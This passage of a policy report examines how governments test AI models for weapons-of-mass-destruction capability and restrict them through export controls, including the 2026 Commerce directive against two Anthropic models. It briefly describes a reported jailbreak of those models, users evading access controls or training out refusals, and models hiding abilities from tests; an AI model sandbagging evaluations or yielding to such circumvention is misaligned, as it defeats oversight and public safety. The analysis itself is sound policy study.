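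These tests cannot show whether anybody is trying to make a weapon. Intelligence services may know who is buying unusual equipment or recruiting specialists. Their reports should affect how urgently the government acts, but they should rarely change its estimate of what the model can do, unless they contain evidence that real users did something with the model that they could not have done without it. A lack of such evidence is only weakly reassuring, since a careful group hides its work.

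The assessors should say how confident they are in their finding and record any disagreement. They could find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that they cannot rule it out. The third finding will probably be the most common, because all the direct evidence comes from harmless substitutes.

An accountable official, such as a minister, should then decide what to do. The testers should not make this decision, because it has drawbacks that their tests do not measure, and because testers who know that their finding will block a product may come under pressure to change the finding.

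The finding should also have an expiry date, because new software tools can make the same model more capable and better safeguards can justify lifting a restriction. A review would let the government compare its earlier judgement with what people have since managed to do with the model.

### Who tests now

In the United States, most of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*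 reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of this work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability. It criticises a proposed federal framework that would leave CAISI to develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models it evaluates. The companies know their models best, so involving them is reasonable as long as they cannot veto a test.

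Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge requires a different tester, because much of that knowledge is secret and a private company cannot lawfully hold it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. It also helped the company build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones.

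Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for chemical and biological risks and has relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. The European Union has clearer legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model if necessary. These powers were due to apply from August 2026. But the Commission lacks the knowledge that a nuclear-armed state has of its own weapons, and most leading developers are American.

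China has no close equivalent to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, is a network of existing research bodies. But the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own assessments. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it used green, yellow and red zones for rising levels of risk. It found none of the models it tested in the red zone, but could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

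### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

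The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order does not mention CBRN weapons. As worded, it would not cover a model that could direct the production of a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. This may make little difference for general-purpose models, since the most capable ones tend to be strong in both areas, but the order leaves out specialised biological models such as Evo 2.

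CBRN testing remains with CAISI under an older policy, the 2025 AI Action Plan. Under that plan, CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions are to build national security evaluations together, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) warns that moving cyber testing out of CAISI's mandate may leave companies unsure which agency to work with.

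Officials finished the framework in early August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the White House planned to show it only to participating companies. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. By mid-September, a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy had produced 132 pages of related records, but officials had blacked out almost everything, as the AI critic Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

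The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears not to have been released since, so outsiders cannot know whether officials extended it to CBRN weapons, though the order did not require them to.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials gave their approval in July. Two weeks before the limited release, OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department use export controls against Anthropic. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more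 hopeful about the order itself. It argues that a workable compulsory system would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it gives no outside experts a way to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while federal agencies still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. They would help catch technical errors, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of industry than of the government.

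A government that copied this arrangement for biological weapons would also have too little time for a laboratory trial. Thirty days is enough for benchmarks and expert red-teaming, but Active Site's trial took eight weeks at the bench and more than a year in all. The assessors would have to rely on trials of earlier models and estimate how much the new one had improved.

### What a test result is worth

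No test is perfect, so a result changes the probability that a model is dangerous but does not prove whether it is. In a hypothetical example, officials estimate before testing that a model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

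90 / (90 + 180) = 33%.

Of the 730 models the test clears, ten (1.4%) are dangerous. A model that tests positive on this fairly good test is still twice as likely to be safe as dangerous.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If officials had begun at 50%, a positive result would have taken them to 82% and a negative one to 11%. They might base the estimate on how earlier models performed and how much the new one has improved on cheaper tests. Surveys of experts are less useful. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security specialists thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Their answers concern AI in general and don't give a probability for any one model.

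A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 33% to 69% if the two tests' errors were unrelated, but tests of the same model often share a weakness. If models sometimes hide their abilities and the test detects only half of the dangerous ones, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 1.4% to 6.5%.

How high the probability must be before a government acts depends on the cost of each error. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, and if acting would prevent the harm, then acting is worthwhile when the probability is above

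F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 9%. The test is then useful because only a positive result justifies action. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, so even a model that passes the test is too risky. The government would need a better test before it could let any such model through.

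A false alarm can delay medical research, cost a company a lot of money and make people less willing to believe the next warning. Missing a real danger might lead to many deaths, and nobody could recall the model if its parameters were public. F also depends on the action the state takes. Monitoring certain users more closely is inexpensive and easy to reverse, while blocking a release is expensive and hard to reverse. At a 33% chance of danger, a government could reasonably require closer monitoring but still allow the release.

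### What the companies have concluded

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November, the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. If he is right, the share of dangerous models that a test catches can vary, and it could be lowest for models that make such a jump, which are the most important to catch.

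OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Critical finding for Astra in cybersecurity, but it appears to have announced no such finding for biology.

In most of these findings, the company says only that it cannot rule the capability out, and neither company has declared that a model can direct production independently. Each company wrote its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and judged whether the threshold had been crossed. The Federation criticises the same concentration of roles in the NSA.

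Companies also hold evidence that a government would otherwise have to gather through intelligence. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases that had come to light between December and August. Bettelheim and Owens report that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which involves enhancing dangerous viruses in order to study them. Raj Panjabi writes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that one researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts.

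Anthropic had to infer what these people intended. *Trump-Xi Summit*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that the company combined technical signs, such as whether the pathogen could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as the user's country, the institution's credibility and attempts to hide an identity or location. In one case, the research was about weakening a pathogen, so the filters did not block it and the model supplied information.

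Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls. The cases are useful evidence of who is asking for help, but they provide little evidence about uplift because Anthropic could not see what happened in the laboratories, though an intelligence service might be able to find out.

### Added risk or ability as such

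A government that has established what a model can do must still decide what would justify restricting it. Hoefer, a Washington policy strategist, describes two approaches. In the first, the government acts only if the model would let an adversary do materially more than the alternatives already available. In the second, it acts whenever the model has a sensitive ability, regardless of the alternatives.

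A state could restrict a model only if it adds risk beyond what people can already do without it. This approach keeps restrictions rare, and it avoids burdening companies and allied countries by restricting an ability that a determined adversary could get elsewhere. A state could instead act as soon as a model has a dangerous ability, even without proof that the model adds something new. Waiting for that proof may be too late, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so this second approach could cover a very large number of them.

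Hoefer also notes that checking whether a model has an ability is much easier than judging added risk, which requires an agency to know what every other model in the world can do and to keep that knowledge current. He expects agencies to gradually adopt the ability test because it is easier, whether or not it is the better policy.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the first approach can go wrong. Reflection, an American AI company, published it in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection's rule is that a release should not add to existing risk. It rates a model "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models, and it gave Beam that rating for both biological and chemical weapons.

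Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on four tests of biological knowledge:

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Practical virology (text questions only) | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

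All 13 models beat the expert figure on the molecular biology and human pathogens tests. These scores do not prove that any of the models could direct weapons production, but a fixed standard based on expert knowledge would justify examining all of them more closely. Under Reflection's rule, the same scores are reassuring because they show that Beam is similar to models people can already download. Beam ranked first on the pathogens test, but the rule does not count this against it because the runner-up was only 0.3 points behind.

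Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot show this, because it had no comparison group working without an AI model. It suggests only that complete beginners make little progress in five hours with either model.

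The chemical rating rests on less evidence. The main published test was a multiple-choice exam, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the best model 78.2%.

Each new release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If every new model makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the best existing model does, and every developer's rule allows a 10% increase, the novice is 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases and 6.7 times as likely after twenty, although no developer has broken its rule. A single careless release anywhere also raises the baseline for everyone else, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the standard.

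Reflection can fairly reply that withholding Beam would not have removed the other 12 models. Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in one test. Only one of the other 12 models refused more, and ten refused less than 36%. But users can train refusals out of an open-weight model.

A government could use different approaches for different purposes. It could use ability to decide whether there is a danger, by comparing all models each year with the tools available on a fixed date. It could then use added risk to decide whether restricting a particular model would help. If models as a whole had become dangerous and no single restriction would help, the government would know to focus on materials, laboratories and medical defences. A developer that compares its own model only with its competitors' would have no reason to reach that conclusion.

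### Agreeing on the response in advance

A finding is of little use unless officials have already decided how to respond to it. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the trigger for an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and advised waiting. Because they had agreed on a trigger, they avoided spending billions of dollars on a false alarm but would have acted if the trigger had been met.

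Panjabi thinks AI lacks this discipline. When Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed a threshold for biological attacks, nothing happened, because nobody had decided what should happen once it was crossed. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 6 October, asks the companies for internal monitoring and independent assessments, but largely leaves them to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

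He proposes three triggers, each with a response:

- Someone without advanced biological training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. The response is independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. The response is watermarking and tracing for biological design tools.
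- There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The response is wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop equipment.

The triggers are well chosen because they concern the step from a digital design to a physical product, and the first is close to independent direction. The responses are weaker because a government would need independent testing to notice the first trigger and tracing tools to notice the second, so both have to be in place beforehand. By contrast, Panjabi's influenza plan called for committing money to vaccines and treatments once its trigger was met. An equivalent for AI might be to suspend access to a model's biological functions while assessors investigate.

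RAND has a more detailed plan of this kind. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) link specific abilities of biological AI tools to policy responses, including steps policymakers can take before a tool gains the ability. They argue that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific technical advances, and that current rules cannot respond in near real time. The plan extends Karnofsky's if-then commitments from companies to public policy, and to the specialised tools that Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

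An if-then plan that commits a government to an expensive response gives officials a reason to conclude that the trigger has not occurred. Graduated responses reduce this temptation, because a cheap first step is easier to take on doubtful evidence. The plan also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so reviewers still have to look for others at each regular review.

### When states misjudge each other's AI

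The discussion so far covers only models that a government can test. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, but neither country can test the other's secret systems, so each has to guess what those systems can do.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in September that states may act on what they believe about each other's AI rather than on what it can do. The warning draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and carry suspicion from one dispute into another. American politicians and executives talk of locking China out of a technology that some of them say could end humanity. Chinese leaders might conclude from this that the United States wants AI for weapons, and might also revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons. Each country could then mistake the other's defensive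 work for preparation for an attack.

This argument is theoretical, and the Initiative does not claim that the scenario has occurred. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, which gives even frightened states reasons to avoid them. But secrecy about assessments could make the problem worse. If a rival learns only that the United States has found a dangerous ability in a model, it cannot tell whether officials restricted the model or gave it to the military.

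Governments could reduce that uncertainty without revealing anything hazardous. They could publish the threshold, the kinds of test they use and the action they took, while keeping the test questions and detailed results secret. Two governments could also try each other's methods on the same open-weight model, which both already have, and compare the results. If the results differed widely, each government would learn that it had been too confident in its estimates of the other's secret systems.

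## Export controls on AI models and their answers

A government that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model needs a legal power to restrict the model. In June 2026 the United States used export control law for this purpose when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Under export controls, governments list sensitive goods, software and technical information, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to certain countries or people must first get a licence. Catch-all controls extend this requirement to unlisted items when there is reason to suspect they will be used for weapons.

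Lawmakers designed export controls for machine parts, chemicals and blueprints. How far these controls cover an AI system that guides someone through weapons production is unsettled.

### Where the control lists come from

Four informal groups of supplier states agree on what their members should control:

- The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers chemical precursors, biological agents and the equipment for making them.
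- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a response to India's nuclear test of 1974, covers nuclear materials and equipment, as well as industrial goods with nuclear uses.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest controls apply to those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so they do not affect small drones.
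- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, including some computers and software.

The groups cannot bind their members, who write the lists into national law and make their own licensing decisions. The groups decide by consensus, so Russia, which belongs to all of them except the Australia Group, could block a new control on AI in the other three. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

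United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, prohibit others from assisting them, and maintain effective export controls. The export duty applies to items that a treaty, supplier group or national list already covers, so an unlisted AI model appears to fall outside it. States must still outlaw helping a terrorist's weapons project, whether or not the help involves AI.

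### One user, seven legal categories

Suppose a foreign user living abroad uses an American company's hosted model. Over six weeks, the model plans the production of an item on a control list, gives the user daily instructions, examines photographs and measurements, and corrects mistakes until the product works. The user registered under a false name and says the work is for an ordinary factory. Nobody at the company has noticed anything unusual.

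Two sets of American rules could apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items and "technology", which is information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and the equivalent information, which is called "technical data".

The Commerce Department defines "required" narrowly, as the information peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled characteristics. Much of what the model tells the user would be ordinary workshop or laboratory advice. A message telling the user that they skipped a step might save the project without containing any controlled information.

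The State Department's rules also cover "defence services", which include helping or training a foreign person to make a weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained during the Biden administration that using an AI system to give such help without authorisation is illegal even if the AI technology is not subject to export controls. Ordinary advice can therefore count as part of a defence service.

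The European Union's law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, has a similar category called "technical assistance". It includes instruction, advice, training and passing on working knowledge or skills, whether electronically or in person. This describes the model's work in the example better than the American definitions of information do. But the category covers only providers with a sufficient connection to the EU and help that relates to an item on the EU's list, and public-domain information is exempt. A provider that knows of a weapons use must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence. If the authorities raise the concern first, the provider automatically needs one.

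If the user were a foreign national living in California, the deemed export rule would apply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Catch-all controls depend on how an export will be used. CSET notes that for more than 30 years the Commerce Department has prohibited unlicensed exports of any American commodity, software or technology if the exporter knows it will support work on missiles or on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A related rule bars Americans and American companies from supporting such work, even with foreign or openly published technology.

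| Legal category | What was exported or provided | What the company must have known | Does it cover the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled technology | Non-public information required to make the item | Nothing, for a civil penalty | Some of the answers |
| Technical data | Non-public information needed to make a weapon | Nothing, for a civil penalty | Some of the answers, if the item is a weapon |
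| Defence services | Help with making a weapon | Nothing, for a civil penalty | All the guidance, if the item is a weapon |
| Deemed export | Controlled technology released inside the United States | Nothing, for a civil penalty | No, because the user is abroad |
| Technical assistance (EU) | Advice, instruction and skills | The weapons use, directly or from the authorities | Only if the company is within the EU's reach and knew |
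| Catch-all control on items | Any non-public technology or software | That a weapons use was at least highly probable | Not until the company knows |
| Ban on support by US persons | Any service that assists the weapons work | That it may assist such work | Not until the company knows |

The exporter is probably the AI company. The Commerce Department's rules define an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control what leaves the country. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue that the foreign user is only the recipient, because the company gives the user access, chooses the safeguards and decides whom to screen.

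Their argument assumes that the model's developer also runs the service, but many people use a model through another company's product. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients that such companies may need their own controls, for instance if foreign employees use an internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model. Two companies might then share responsibility, with neither able to see the whole project.

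Under the categories that require knowledge, a company counts as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable or deliberately avoids learning it. Exporters must also resolve suspicious circumstances, known as "red flags", before they proceed. A company that found a user like this one and kept serving them would have little defence. It is less clear whether a company has knowledge when an automated filter flags a conversation and no employee reads the warning.

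### Are a model's answers already covered?

Khawam and Schnabel think existing export control law clearly covers some AI answers. The definitions of "technology" and "technical data" apply to information regardless of its author. A detailed drawing of a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it leaked from a factory or came from a model. Civil liability is strict, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model into producing the drawing.

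The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapon. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to bypass safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more.

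The tests show that models can produce such information, but not how often they do. An expert's opinion that an answer would probably qualify as export-controlled is weaker evidence than a State Department ruling. Nobody made anything from the answers, so the tests are not evidence that a model could direct production. The institute has sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide, but this prevents outsiders from checking the classifications.

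The most obvious legal obstacle is that both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, and models learn largely from public text. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not itself a publication. The State Department's exclusion is also narrower than Commerce's, since it covers only information made public through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research.

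The argument about combining facts matters most for weapons production, but it is hard to apply. Someone would have to compare each answer with everything in print, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether ten published facts in a useful order amount to something new. The rules on defence services and on support by US persons avoid this problem because they govern the help itself.

Export rules also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, whereas a model answers in seconds. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that companies cannot reliably check every answer, that blocking whole technical fields would severely limit their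 models, and that doing neither may break the law.

This dilemma is less severe for chemical and biological weapons than for items such as aircraft parts. American catch-all controls on those weapons apply to every destination, so a company that knows a user's purpose doesn't have to establish the user's nationality. The forbidden subject matter is also much narrower, and the leading companies already try to refuse such requests. Khawam and Schnabel themselves want the government to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest.

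Open-weight release creates a gap in export controls that better screening cannot close. The Commerce Department's rules generally exclude software that is available to the public without restriction. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see users' questions or the model's answers, so it wouldn't notice if someone used the model for weapons work. An American who used the model to help a foreign weapons programme would still break the rule on support, but American law usually wouldn't reach a foreigner using a foreign model abroad.

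Developers can manage the export risk from their own staff more easily than the risk from customers. An unreleased model may be more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards, and many of the people working on it are foreign nationals. Universities and defence contractors already handle this kind of risk with technology control plans, which combine access rules, staff screening, training, audits and records of use. Recording employees' conversations with a model would be much easier than verifying the identities of millions of customers.

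### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control the models themselves through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models to any user in a foreign country, including an ally, because officials believed that every copy abroad increased the risk of theft or diversion.

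The bureau justified the controls partly by the risk of weapons production. It warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts "protocols and troubleshooting information" that would let them design and produce weapons cheaply. It also cited assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction.

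But the control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what they could do with weapons, and it exempted open-weight models. A small specialised model could fall below the limit no matter how useful it was for work with pathogens. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each release of a more powerful open model would have reduced the number of controlled models. The rule would have made it harder for a rival state to obtain a model's weights, but would not have affected a foreign customer who only sent questions to a hosted model.

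In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, so the control on weights was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export or foreign transfer of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access by a foreign national counted as an export, even if the person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public, while Mythos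 had some safeguards removed and went to a limited group.

Anthropic could not distinguish foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig called the case the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The reporting ties the directive to security concerns, mainly about hacking. None of it mentions a finding that either model could direct the production of a weapon.

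The facts behind the directive are in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

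Officials had reason to take any jailbreak seriously, because experts thought Mythos could greatly accelerate cyberattacks if the wrong people obtained it. Anthropic replied that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It did not claim the safeguards were perfect, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release one.

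Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, and criticises the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. According to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

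Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A commentary in War on the Rocks noted the suspicion of retaliation, but its criticism was that, even if the government's technical evidence was sound, there was no trusted, standard process for evaluating it and choosing a proportionate response.

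### Was access an export?

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a transaction that would not normally require one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons work. No previous letter was known to cover every foreign national worldwide.

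Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a second power over items that may reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those services, but found no precedent for using the second power to justify a worldwide restriction.

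It was harder to establish whether anything had left the country. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. At the end of June 2026, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown took this as a sign that the department did not yet have that power.

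Harvard Law Review reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, which computers run. The exclusion applies even though someone with enough patience can work back from object code to source code. A Fable user receives even less than object code, since the company sends only an answer and keeps the program.

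Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. But under Commerce's guidance, merely potential access to technology is not a release. The treatment of object code also suggests that the mere possibility of copying a model through its answers would not count as one.

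Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology, in which case Khawam and Schnabel's argument would again be relevant. Commerce did not rely on this suggestion. Its letter named the two models but no controlled items that their answers could help someone make.

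The critics have the better argument about access because Commerce's own opinions support them. An order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would not have stopped any foreign customers from using the models.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the directive aside. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Three days later Commerce exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction, but Fable remained unavailable.

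Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. A company source said Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the disputed technique.

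### The November rule

Commerce's next major AI rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule formally repealed most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. Its main new restriction requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

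The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the development of more effective weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the rule. The rule will make it harder for Chinese companies to train or run large models on rented American chips. But it sets no threshold for what a model can do, and none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns customers' access to American models or the answers they receive. There appears to be no official guidance on when a model's answer is an export.

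The rule sets a useful precedent because its licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving a restricted company after the chips have arrived. The legal duty therefore depends on how people use the equipment. Commerce attached this condition to the chips, which let it avoid deciding whether remote access is itself an export. It could not do the same for a foreign user of a model that runs in the United States, because no chip has crossed a border.

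### Licensing a continuing service

A licence normally covers an identifiable item, recipient and purpose. In the six-week example, the company knows neither the recipient nor the purpose, and the item does not exist at the start because the model produces its guidance in response to what goes wrong. Each answer might be too ordinary to control, even though the answers together replace an expert. The company may also update the model halfway through. Hoefer argues more generally that authorities built for separate transfers are an awkward fit for models that anyone can use at any time.

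The June directive treated access to a model as an export and used nationality as the legal test. A company that did not know its users' nationalities therefore had to shut out all of them, including Americans. If a model were found to be capable of directing weapons production, a government might accept such a shutdown for a few days. A nationality test would be a poor permanent rule, because it would block legitimate research and would not stop an American from misusing the model.

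Commerce could write a control that fits better. Mayer Brown suggests using the department's existing temporary category for items not yet on its main list. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish a control that applied to every developer. It might cover models that had passed a defined test of directing production, with access for screened institutions. Officials would first have to decide whether to count a model's ability itself or only the risk it adds, and Congress might need to settle the question of remote access.

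The existing rules on defence services, technical assistance and support for weapons work suit such a model better than the rules on information, because they cover continuing help. Those that apply only to knowing support are effective only if somebody watches for signs of a weapons project. Anthropic accepted monitoring duties to get the June controls lifted, but its agreement with the government does not bind other developers. A general rule could require every developer of a sufficiently capable hosted model to monitor for weapons work, stop serving users who attempt it and report what it finds.

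Even that rule would need a basis outside export law to cover everyone. If an American company's model guided an American user through production in the United States, with no foreign person involved, there would be no export to license.

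## Weapons treaties, nuclear safeguards and screening of DNA orders

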